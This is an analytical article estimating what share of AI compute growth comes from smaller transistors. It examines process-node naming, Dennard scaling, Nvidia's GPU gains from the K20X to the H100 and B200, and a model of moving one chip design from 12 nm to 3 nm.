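# How much of AI compute growth comes from smaller transistors

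## What AI compute growth is made of

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is the number of these it can do each second, written FLOP/s. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators, which do many multiplications and additions at once. The American company Nvidia designs the accelerators that supply most of the world's AI computing capacity. Its accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because GPUs were first made for drawing images.

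The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Part of that growth comes from smaller transistors, the electrical switches that make up chips. The rest comes from larger chips, specialised circuits, shorter number formats, longer training runs and more money. To separate these sources, we first need to write training compute as a product of factors.

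### From money to operations

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate a model's training compute from its hardware by multiplying four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × training time

The peak is the speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies the formula to ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020 whose developers reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s. If the run achieved 30% of that, it used 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

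Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of their chips' peak performance, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. This fraction, the utilisation, cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot drive growth for long. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models with usable estimates, though the uncertainty range includes no growth. At that rate, a developer starting from 40% would reach 100% in under ten years.

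Spending affects compute through the number of chips, which equals spending on chips divided by the price per chip. Spending here means the value of the hardware in use, which is more than the cost of a single run because the developer keeps the chips afterwards.

The peak speed of a chip is itself a product:

peak FLOP/s per chip = transistor density × silicon area × operations per transistor per cycle × clock speed

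Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, so multiplying it by a chip's area gives the number on the chip. The clock sets how many cycles the circuits run each second. A hypothetical chip with 100 million transistors per square millimetre and an area of 800 square millimetres has 80 billion transistors. If its clock runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second and its peak speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then at peak it completes one operation per cycle for every 120,000 transistors. The ratio is this high because a multiplier needs thousands of transistors, and many more go into on-chip memory, control and off-chip connections. Specialised circuits and shorter number formats raise speed by reducing the number of transistors needed per operation.

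Engineers sometimes leave out the ratio. *Systolic Array-based Architecture for Low-Bit Integerized Vision Transformers* (2025), a paper on an accelerator for image models, compares hardware from different generations by treating throughput as proportional to clock × density × die size (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer). This works only if the chip's design stays the same. AI chip designs have changed, so the ratio is needed as a fourth factor.

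### What a process node is

Chipmakers increase density by moving to a new process node, a generation of manufacturing with a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel Moore recounts that the number once stood for two lengths that happened to be about equal: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, so a transistor took about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and density doubled.

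In the mid-1990s, manufacturers began to shrink gates faster than wires. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2011, Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates and a wiring half-pitch of 40 nm, so no obvious feature on the chip measured 22 nm. Intel complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, an article on TelecomTV, that some companies had advanced their node names with little or no increase in density.

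Two real lengths are more informative: the smallest distance from gate to gate and the smallest distance from wire to wire. Their product approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Moore gives them as 48 and 36 nm at the 5 nm node, which implies a maximum of about 580 million transistors per square millimetre. The densest memory array he reports on that node reached 286 million, and ordinary logic is less dense than memory, so density depends partly on what the designers put on the chip.

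In ordinary processors, larger dies and tighter layouts have added to the gains from smaller transistors. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, that in the 25 years after Intel's 80386 of 1985, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold while the number per chip grew 16,000-fold. Dies grew from 103 to as much as 296 square millimetres, which explains part of the difference, and tighter layouts explain much of the rest.

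A new node also lets transistors switch faster or use less energy per switch. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, publishes the gains it expects customers to see. Its figures for the 3 nm step come from a TSMC page on mobile chips. The letters at the end of a node's name mark variants.

| Step | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|
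| N16 to N7 | up to 30% higher | up to 55% lower | 3× |
| N5 to N3E | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | about 1.6× |
| N3E to N2P | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.2× |
| N2 to A14 (planned for 2028) | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 1.2× |

A designer can take the full gain in speed, the full saving in power, or some of each. These figures come from the company selling the process, and they slightly overstate the gain for a whole chip. From N3E to N2P, TSMC gives a density gain of 1.2× for logic but only 1.15× for a complete chip, which also contains memory and other circuits.

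Some of the gains from a new node come from changes other than dimensional scaling, which means fitting in more transistors by making them and their wiring smaller. TSMC's A16 moves the power supply lines to the back of the silicon, which frees space for signals on the front. Compared with N2P, the company expects 8 to 10% more speed or 15 to 20% less power, with at most 1.10 times the density. Attributing all of these gains to smaller transistors would overstate their contribution.

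### Dennard scaling and the power limit

For about three decades, transistor density, speed and energy efficiency improved together. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens if manufacturers reduce a transistor's voltage in step with its dimensions. If both fall by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in each square millimetre, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy used each time a transistor switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or about a third, of its previous value. A chip of the same size could therefore do nearly three times as much switching for the same power, without running hotter.

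Real processors departed from this rule well before it failed. Designers split the work into shorter steps, which let clock speeds rise faster than the transistors alone allowed. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without such changes, processors of around 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz. Power per square millimetre rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005.

Dennard scaling ended because voltage could not keep falling as transistors shrank. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and lowering that threshold exponentially increases the current that leaks through when the transistor is off. The rate of that increase depends on temperature and does not change as transistors shrink. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz et al., 2005) reported that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, from the 130 nm generation onward, and called power the number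 one problem in chip design. The insulating layer under the gate had also become so thin that current leaked through it, according to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026). That article dates the halt in processor clock speeds to 2007, while Danowitz and colleagues see them stagnating from 2000, so the mid-2000s is a reasonable middle date.

Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives round figures for the change. Each generation used to double the number of transistors and allow 2.8 times as many switches per unit of energy, so the clock could run 1.4 times as fast at the same power. Later generations still doubled the transistors but only doubled the switches per unit of energy, so the clock could not run faster without using more power.

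Designers responded with parallelism. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed and use less energy, if the task can be split between them. AI's matrix arithmetic splits very well, and a GPU has thousands of such units on one chip. Power is still a limit, however. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a figure of around 1,000 watts for a current accelerator, and that power has to be supplied and the heat removed.

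According to TSMC's figures, density tripled from N16 to N7 while the energy per switch fell to 45%, so a fully packed chip at an unchanged clock would have drawn 1.35 times as much power, and so produced 1.35 times as much heat, per square millimetre. From N3E to N2P, density rises by 20% and the energy per switch falls to 64%, so the same chip would produce only 0.77 times as much heat per square millimetre. Heat falls at the newest node mainly because density now improves so little, and the energy saving has become more valuable than the density gain.

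### Log shares and the attribution problem

When several factors multiply to produce growth, logarithms give each factor's share. A factor's log share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of the total growth. Suppose training compute rises eightfold because a developer uses four times as many chips and each is twice as fast. Eightfold growth is three doublings, two from the larger number of chips and one from faster chips, so the log shares are two thirds (log 4 / log 8) and one third (log 2 / log 8). Percentage increases are unsuitable for this because the separate increases of 300% and 100% do not add up to the total increase of 700%. Epoch AI uses log shares to divide the growth of training compute.

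A factor's log share is the fraction of the doublings in compute that it accounts for, not the fraction of compute that would be lost without it. In this example, faster chips have a log share of one third, but without them compute would rise fourfold instead of eightfold, so the final total would be half as large. A factor that shrinks, such as a falling clock speed, has a negative share, and the other shares then sum to more than one.

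It is harder to decide which factor a gain belongs to. Suppose a new node doubles density, and designers use all the extra transistors for a matrix circuit that makes the chip four times as fast. In the product above, density and operations per transistor each contribute a factor of two, so each has a log share of one half. But if the circuit would not have fitted on the old node, there would have been no gain without the new one, and one could fairly credit the new node with the whole fourfold increase. The log share describes how the finished chip differs from its predecessor, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain would have been lost without the new node.

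Danowitz and colleagues used the switching delay of a standard circuit to estimate how fast old designs of ordinary processors would run on newer nodes. They concluded that manufacturing and design had contributed almost equally to performance since the 80386, but they credited manufacturing only with faster switching. With that effect removed, performance still rose as the 0.37 power of the transistor count, so doubling the transistors went with about 29% more speed. Most of those transistors existed because of new nodes, and attributing this gain to manufacturing as well would raise its share well above half. However, a correlation cannot prove that the designs needed every transistor they used.

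Designers can make room for new circuits without a new node by removing old ones. Nvidia's B300 has few units for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) infer that Nvidia used the freed transistors for shorter number formats. Such a gain counts as design under either accounting.

The share of compute growth that comes from transistor density depends on how total growth is measured. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Nvidia's tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one instruction, in the same trend as its general-purpose units because the two compete for space on the chip. They find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year. Earlier work by Epoch AI kept the two apart, covered a wider range of chips and found 36%. If density grew by 20% a year, for example, it would account for 38% of the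 first trend and 59% of the second on a log scale.

### Per chip, per square millimetre, per watt and per dollar

Performance per chip is the most familiar measure, but smaller transistors account for less of the growth in it than in the other measures, because it also rises with silicon area. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat two dies joined in one package as a single GPU, so a manufacturer can nearly double performance per chip without improving the transistors.

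Dividing performance by chip area removes the effect of chip size. Performance per square millimetre depends only on transistor density, clock speed and operations per transistor, so the process node accounts for a larger share of its growth. American export rules use a version of this measure, called "performance density", to stop sellers from avoiding a limit on chip performance by offering smaller chips with the same technology.

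Performance per watt is the natural measure for a data centre with a fixed power supply. A smaller node improves it by reducing the energy each transistor uses to switch, while higher density helps only indirectly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, performance per chip grew 69% a year and performance per watt grew 55%. The difference comes from the chips' rising power draw.

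By TSMC's figures, a block of logic moved unchanged from N3E to N2P at the same clock speed delivers 1.2 times the performance per square millimetre and 1.56 times the performance per watt. But performance per chip does not change if the designer keeps the same number of transistors and lets the die shrink.

Performance per dollar, or price-performance, links hardware to spending, and a better node may not improve it. If TSMC charged 20% more per square millimetre for N2P, the density gain would provide no additional computing per dollar of silicon. Processor silicon is also only part of an AI chip's cost. The most expensive component is the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data. Across all the Nvidia datacentre GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues examined, 16-bit speed grew 62% a year per chip but only 41% a year per dollar, because launch prices rose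 about 15% a year.

Profit margins distort the measure further. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 give Google's TPU v6e almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. Epoch prices the Google chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the Nvidia chip at what customers pay Nvidia, so part of the gap reflects Nvidia's profit.

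## Nvidia's thousandfold gain in ten years, from the K20X to the H100

Between 2012 and 2022, the peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on AI arithmetic rose about a thousandfold. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, divided this gain into four factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference (Dally, 2023). He credits new process nodes with a factor of only 2.5. We can check that figure against the transistor counts, die areas and power that Nvidia publishes for its chips.

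Dally is discussing inference, which means running a trained model, but his speeds are peaks and were not measured on any particular model. The first chip in the series, the K20X, has 2,688 arithmetic units and a clock of 732 million cycles a second, according to Nvidia's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (2013). Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak is 2,688 × 732 million × 2, or 3.94 trillion operations a second. The table shows the whole series and uses the node names from Dally's later lecture in Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

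| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Gain over previous chip | Node | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | | 28 nm | 32-bit arithmetic |
| M40 | 6.84 | 1.7× | 28 nm | more units, faster clock |
| P100 | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16 nm | 16-bit arithmetic |
| V100 | 125 | 5.9× | 16 nm | tensor cores |
| Q8000 | 261 | 2.1× | 16 nm | 8-bit tensor cores |
| A100 | 1,248 | 4.8× | 7 nm | sparsity |
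| H100 | 4,000 | 3.2× | 5 nm | 8-bit floating point |

### Dally's four factors

The H100's speed divided by the K20X's is 1,015. Dally's four factors multiply to 1,000, so they account for the whole gain.

| Factor | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Number representation | 16× | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% |
| Process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

The gain from number representation comes from storing each number in fewer bits. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers (FP32), and the H100 can work with 8-bit numbers (FP8). To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Two halvings give the factor of 16. But on Nvidia's specification sheets, each halving only doubles the speed. A comparison across formats also overstates the gain for anyone who stays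 with one format.

Without the 2.5-fold gain from process improvements, the total gain would have been 400-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, describes process improvements as only 1/40 of the thousandfold gain. Dividing 2.5 by 1,000 gives 1/400, not 1/40, and neither fraction is very meaningful, because the factors multiply rather than add.

This run of improvements is called "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2018 keynote, Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. His tenfold figure was generous to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which implies less than a sixfold gain in five years. According to *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on Nvidia's own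 blog, the magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column later popularised it. The column used Dally's figure of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, which is the A100's speed divided by the K20X's.

In 2020 the journalist Joel Hruska objected in ExtremeTech that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's law. The Chip Letter replies that the gains depended only partly on Moore's law and would have been dramatic without it. Dally's factors support that reply if 2.5 is the right factor for process improvements.

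### How complex instructions save energy

Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it uses energy to fetch an instruction from memory, decode it, and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a GPU, whatever the instruction does. The arithmetic in a single 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so almost all the energy goes to overhead. Nvidia's solution was to make each instruction do more arithmetic.

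The first step was an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the results. The V100 then introduced tensor cores, which multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add the result to a third matrix in one instruction. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Combining them also reduces fetching, because the two matrices being multiplied hold only 32 numbers in total, while 64 separate multiplications would need 128.

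| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead in Dally's table | 30 pJ ÷ arithmetic | 30 pJ ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add, 16-bit | 1.5 pJ | 2000% | 2000% | 95% |
| Four-element dot product | 6 pJ | 500% | 500% | 83% |
| Matrix multiply, 16-bit | 110 pJ | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Matrix multiply, 8-bit | 160 pJ | 16% | 19% | 16% |

Dally's percentages use two different denominators. For the two smaller instructions, he divides the overhead by the energy of the arithmetic alone, but his figures for the matrix instructions fit only if he divides by the total energy, including overhead. This makes the improvement look larger than it is. As a share of total energy, overhead fell from 95% for the single multiply-add to 16% for the 8-bit matrix instruction.

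Energy per operation is a clearer measure. A single multiply-add uses 31.5 picojoules for two operations, or about 16 each. The 16-bit matrix instruction uses 140 picojoules for 128 operations, or 1.1 each. That is a 14-fold reduction in the same number format, close to the 12.5 that Dally credits to complex instructions. The arithmetic itself uses about 0.8 picojoules per operation in both cases. All the energies in Dally's table are for a 45 nm process, so none of the reduction comes from smaller transistors.

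The speeds of real chips also suggest that this gain did not need a new node. Dally classifies both the P100 and the V100 as 16 nm chips, yet the V100 is 5.9 times as fast. A larger die or a faster clock may explain part of the speedup, but the tensor cores explain most of it.

Complex instructions cannot provide such a large gain again. Dally said in the Singapore lecture that overhead was down to about 11% on the GPUs Nvidia was then shipping, so removing all of it would make the chips only about 1.1 times as efficient. Researchers call such diminishing returns to specialisation the accelerator wall.

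### Sparsity

The last factor of two comes from skipping multiplications by zero. Many of a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are close to zero. Dally and his colleague Song Han wrote in 2015 that engineers could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. But the zeros fall in irregular places, and the control circuits needed to skip them cancel much of the benefit. Dally spent the next four or five years looking for a method that worked well in hardware.

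Nvidia's answer, introduced with the A100, is 2:4 structured sparsity. It works in four steps:

1. Developers train the network normally.
2. In every group of four weights, they set at least two to zero, choosing those already closest to zero.
3. They train the network further, so that the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones.
4. They store only the non-zero weights, with a short code for the position of each.

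The chip uses the position codes to pick out the matching inputs, then does half as many multiplications in a regular pattern. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, so the H100's 4,000 trillion operations a second is an "effective" speed. The chip actually performs at most 2,000 trillion.

This doubling is hard to obtain in practice. The procedure above prunes the network after the main training run, when developers have already used most of the training compute. For inference, they must prune and retrain each model and check that it is still accurate. Because the pattern is fixed, a network with 90% zeros gains no more than one with 50%, and a network gains nothing if it cannot lose half of the weights in every group. Dally lists sparser patterns and sparsity in both inputs and weights as future directions.

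Even a pruned model may not run twice as fast. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip reads every weight from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and uses each weight in only one multiplication. The speed then depends on how fast the chip can read from memory, so faster arithmetic makes little difference. Sparse weights reduce the memory needed by less than half, because the position codes also take up space.

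Without sparsity, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is about 500-fold, and the process factor's log share rises from 13% to 15%.

### Testing the process factor

Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) lists the transistor count and area of the K20X's chip, the GK110, under a sister product, the K40. Nvidia (2022) gives preliminary figures for the H100. The H100's clock speed in the table follows from its 32-bit speed and number of 32-bit units.

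| | K20X | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 80 billion | 11.3× |
| Die area | 551 mm² | 814 mm² | 1.5× |
| Transistors per mm² | 12.9 million | 98.3 million | 7.6× |
| Clock | 732 MHz | about 1,780 MHz | 2.4× |
| Power | 235 W | 700 W | 3.0× |

The *Tesla K20X* page in the hardware database TechPowerUp gives the K20X's die area as 561 mm², which would raise the density ratio to 7.8. About 7% of the K20X's arithmetic units and about 8% of the H100's processing blocks are switched off, and because these shares are similar, they hardly affect the comparison.

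We can break down the gain using the product from the previous section, density × area × operations per transistor per cycle × clock speed. Density rose 7.6-fold, area 1.5-fold and clock speed 2.4-fold, so operations per transistor per cycle must have risen about 37-fold to give the total gain of 1,015-fold. On a log scale, density accounts for 29% of the gain, area for 6%, clock speed for 13% and operations per transistor per cycle for 52%. If we credit new nodes with the increase in density, their share is 29%, more than twice Dally's 13%.

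The two results differ because Dally used performance per watt to decide how much of the gain to credit to process, as he explained in the Singapore lecture. He supported the figure with the metal pitch, the distance between one wire and the next, which shrank slightly less than threefold between 28 nm and 4 nm. Pitch is a length, but density depends on area, so if lengths shrink 2.8-fold in both directions, density rises by 2.8², or 7.6 with unrounded figures. Dally's pitch and Nvidia's transistor counts are therefore consistent with the same amount of shrinkage. On a log scale, counting that shrinkage as a length credits process with exactly half the share of the gain that counting it as an area does.

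| What we credit to new nodes | Factor | Share of the 1,000-fold gain | Share without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt (Dally) | 2.5× | 13% | 15% |
| Shrinkage in length | 2.8× | 15% | 16% |
| Density | 7.6× | 29% | 33% |
| Density and clock speed | 18.5× | 42% | 47% |

Dally's row assumes that power limits the chip, so extra transistors help only as far as the energy budget allows their use. The density row assumes that space is the limit and that designers use the additional transistors as productively as the old ones. It leaves out any gain from faster switching. The last row overstates the node's contribution by attributing the whole increase in clock speed to it. Nvidia's M40 ran at up to 1,114 MHz on the same 28 nm node as the K20X, so nearly half of the clock gain, on a log scale, came before the first change of node.

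To see which limit matters, suppose Nvidia had built the H100's design at the K20X's density. Its 80 billion transistors would have needed about 6,200 mm² of silicon, more than seven times the reticle limit of about 858 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A single 814 mm² die would have held only 10.5 billion transistors and performed about 520 trillion operations a second instead of 4,000 trillion. If each operation took 2.5 times as much energy, as Dally's factor implies, this chip would have drawn about 230 watts.

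Such a chip would reach its area limit long before its power limit. For a single die, the newer nodes were therefore worth a factor of at least 7.6, and more if the older transistors could not have run at the H100's clock speed. The owner of a data centre with a fixed power supply could limit the loss in total speed to a factor of 2.5, but would have to buy three of the older chips in place of each H100.

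### Gains that the four factors leave out

The K20X and the H100 both have ordinary 32-bit units, which provide a separate check on Dally's split. These units gain nothing from shorter number formats, matrix instructions or sparsity, so if the split were exact, their combined speed would have risen only by the process factor of 2.5. According to Nvidia's figures, it rose 15-fold, from 3.94 to 60 trillion operations a second. The H100 has 6.3 times as many of these units, and they run at 2.4 times the clock speed.

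The rest of the thousandfold gain can be read from the H100's other speeds. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on the ordinary units doubles the speed to 120 trillion. Tensor cores raise it 8.3-fold to 1,000 trillion. FP8 doubles that, and sparsity doubles it again. This gives a second breakdown of the same total:

| Source of the gain | Dally | From the H100's own speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 4× |
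| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 8.3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Everything else | 2.5× | 15× |

In this version, "everything else" has a log share of 39%. It includes smaller transistors, the larger die, higher power and better circuit design, so it is not an estimate of the process share. The result shows that Dally's factors for number formats and instructions include gains that came from having more transistors and running them faster.

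The largest omission in Dally's breakdown is power. His process factor is a gain per watt, but his total is a gain per chip, and the H100 draws three times as much power as the K20X. The gain per watt was about 340-fold, and a process factor of 2.5 accounts for 16% of that on a log scale. The extra power did not raise speed proportionally. According to Nvidia's H100 white paper, a 350-watt version delivers 65% of the 700-watt version's performance across ten applications. The 350-watt version also has fewer active units, but the comparison suggests that doubling the power raises speed by only about half.

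Separating the steps that moved to a new node from those that didn't gives another check. Three of the six steps in Dally's series stayed on the same node and together raised speed 21-fold. The other three raised it 47-fold, including a factor of two each from the P100's switch to 16-bit numbers and the A100's sparsity. Without those two factors, the steps to new nodes brought a 12-fold gain, or 36% of the total on a log scale. This still includes gains from larger dies and better designs, but it leaves out gains from later uses of transistors that a new node had made available, such as the V100's tensor cores.

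Nvidia attributes the H100's roughly sixfold gain over the A100 to 22% more processing blocks, twice the speed per block, a factor of two from FP8 and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. It lists no separate factor for the process node, but says in the same article that the new node made it possible to add blocks and raise the clock speed. The node's contribution is therefore included in those two factors. Density rose 1.5-fold between the two chips, on dies of nearly equal size, which gives density a log share of 22% of the gain.

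### The later version: 5,000-fold in twelve years

Dally later extended the series to the B200, a GPU from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a set of slides for a National Academies workshop, gives the B200's peak as 20,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, about 5,000 times the K20X's speed. The number-representation factor rises from 16 to 32 and the process factor from 2.5 to 3, while complex instructions and sparsity stay at 12.5 and 2. Die size adds a new factor of 2, because the B200 joins two dies of nearly the largest printable size.

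These factors multiply to 4,800, and process again accounts for 13% of the gain on a log scale. From the H100 to the B200, the process factor grew only 1.2-fold, while the second die and the shorter number format each doubled performance. Dally said in Singapore that the 5,000-fold gain was really 2,500-fold, since the B200 is two dies joined together.

The newer slides also report that energy efficiency improved 1,250-fold over the same twelve years, so power per GPU must have risen about fourfold. When the process factor and the total are both measured per watt, the process share is 15%. Leaving out die size, the remaining factors multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain that Dally reports, so some of them must reflect increases in speed that also took more power.

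Dally estimates that the compute used to train a leading model rose 10-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the frontier models of 2024. He attributes a factor of 5,000 to faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 to using more of them at once. On a log scale, his threefold process gain would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute.

That calculation overstates the contribution of GPUs, because the 5,000-fold figure is for sparse 4-bit inference on a chip that was new in 2024. A developer training in dense 16-bit arithmetic on H100s had chips about 250 times as fast as the K20X. The other 40,000-fold would have had to come from more chips, longer runs and better use of each chip. With Dally's process factor of 2.5 for the H100, the process share of training compute would be about 6%. It would be about 13% if we attribute the increase in density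 to new nodes.

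## One chip design moved from 12 nm to 3 nm

Nvidia changed its chip designs along with its process nodes, so comparing the K20X with the H100 mixes the effects of both. In *Defying Moore* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Davies and Sankaralingam use a model to separate them. They move the design of a deep-learning chip of about 800 mm² from 12 nm to 3 nm and fill the same area with more of the same circuits. They calculate that the 3 nm chip would run large language models at most 2.9 times as fast. A design moved from 7 nm to 3 nm would run them 1.45 times as fast.

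The paper contrasts its figure of 2.9 with the eightfold increase in transistors that would come from doubling density in each of three generations. But its 3 nm chip does have 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits as the 12 nm chip. Most of the gap between 2.9 and eight arises because the comparison keeps memory speed fixed.

### Amdahl's law and the formula

The model sorts a program's operations into three kinds. Compute-bound operations, mainly multiplications of large matrices, take as long as the arithmetic takes. Bandwidth-bound operations, such as adding two large arrays, do little arithmetic on a lot of data, so the speed of the memory sets their pace. Latency-bound operations keep neither the arithmetic units nor the memory busy, because the chip is mostly waiting for small or scattered pieces of data. The formula is:

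speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Here r_bw, r_c and r_l are the fractions of the old chip's running time spent on bandwidth-bound, compute-bound and latency-bound work, and they add up to 1. The terms s_bw, s_c and s_l are the factors by which the new chip speeds up each kind of work. The sum in brackets is the new running time as a fraction of the old one.

This is a form of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part took. If a quarter of the time goes to work that gets no faster, the whole job can run at most four times as fast.

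For the move from 12 nm to 3 nm, the authors set the three speedups as follows:

- **Bandwidth:** s_bw = 1. Designers can attach the same high-bandwidth memory to a chip on either node, so the node gets no credit for faster memory.
- **Compute:** s_c = 6.7 × 2.165 = 14.5. The first factor is the increase in arithmetic circuits in the same area, and the second is the increase in clock speed from faster transistors.
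- **Latency:** s_l = 6.7^γ, with γ between 0.25 and 1. Larger caches and extra circuits help this work less than proportionally. With γ = 0.5, the speedup is 2.6.

In the headline case, 64% of the old running time is compute-bound, 10% is latency-bound and the remaining 26% is bandwidth-bound.

| Kind of work | Old time | Speedup | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | 0.64 | 14.5× | 0.044 |
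| Bandwidth-bound | 0.26 | 1× | 0.260 |
| Latency-bound | 0.10 | 2.6× | 0.039 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.9× | 0.343 |

After the move, the chip spends three quarters of its time on bandwidth-bound work, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the total speedup to only 3.3. The result varies little with γ, from 2.7 at γ = 0.25 to 3.1 at γ = 1.

The 64% is a bigger problem because it is the compute-bound share for BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on an imagined 3 nm successor to the H100, while the formula needs the share on the old chip. On Nvidia's V100, which uses a 12 nm refinement of the 16 nm node, the measured shares were 72% compute-bound, 25% bandwidth-bound and 3% latency-bound. Those shares give a speedup of 3.2, close to the headline figure. But if the headline shares described the 3 nm chip, the same work would have taken 9.8 times as long at 12 nm with equally fast memory.

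The 1.45-fold gain from 7 nm to 3 nm has a similar weakness. It is the 2.9-fold gain from 12 to 3 nm divided by the 2.0-fold gain from 12 to 7 nm. At 7 nm the arithmetic is already faster, and only about 37% of the chip's time is compute-bound. A program that spends 64% of its time on compute-bound work at 7 nm, with the other shares as in the headline case, would gain 2.1-fold from the move to 3 nm.

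### Predicted and measured speedups

To test the formula, Davies and Sankaralingam ran six programs from MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks, on the V100 and its 7 nm successor, the A100. They measured how the V100's running time was divided, and took the compute and bandwidth speedups from the two chips' peak figures.

| Program | Task | Compute-bound on V100 | Measured speedup | Predicted speedup |
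|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | image classification | 36% | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| SSD-ResNet34 | object detection | 55% | 1.8× | 2.1× |
| BERT | language | 72% | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| DLRM | recommendation | 26% | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| RNN-T | speech recognition | 80% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| UNET | medical images | 56% | 2.1× | 2.1× |

The formula never underpredicts, and it is within about 10% for BERT. It is least accurate for DLRM. The paper's measurements show that DLRM spends 65% of its V100 time on latency-bound work, but this test sets the latency share to zero.

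The test uses the A100's real speeds, so it checks only how faster arithmetic carries over to a whole program, not how much faster a new node makes the arithmetic. The paper's scaling figures for 12 to 7 nm are 2.5 times the density and 1.35 times the clock speed, which imply 3.4 times the arithmetic speed on a die of equal size. The A100's die is about as large as the V100's. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the A100's peak as 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, only 2.5 times the V100's 125 trillion, even though Nvidia had also redesigned the tensor cores.

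Clock speed explains much of the difference. It fell from about 1.5 GHz on the V100 to 1.4 GHz on the A100. The fastest H100 reaches about 1.8 GHz, which is 1.2 times as fast as the V100, but the scaling figures for 5 nm imply almost twice as fast.

Davies and Sankaralingam base their scaling figures largely on equations that Aaron Stillmaker and Bevan Baas published in 2017. Sarangi and Baas (2021) later checked those equations against real silicon in *DeepScaleTool*. They found that the equations predict a 19% cut in switching delay from 10 to 7 nm, where TSMC had reported 10%. The equations stop at 7 nm, so the figures for 5 and 3 nm are extrapolations or come from elsewhere.

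The density figures are somewhat optimistic too. They imply a 1.8-fold gain from 7 to 5 nm, which is also what TSMC advertised. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* reports that Apple's first 5 nm phone chip achieved a 1.49-fold gain. The H100 gained about as much over the A100. On-chip memory shrinks more slowly than logic, and the LessWrong post *the pace of progress 4 years later* puts the memory's density gain at the 2 nm generation at just under 20%. But replacing 1.8 with 1.5 lowers the headline result only from 2.9 to 2.8, because fixed memory bandwidth dominates that case.

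### How compute-bound are large training runs?

The workload matters much more. If 90% of the old chip's time is compute-bound and the rest is bandwidth-bound, the new running time is 0.90/14.5 + 0.10 = 0.162 of the old one, a speedup of 6.2.

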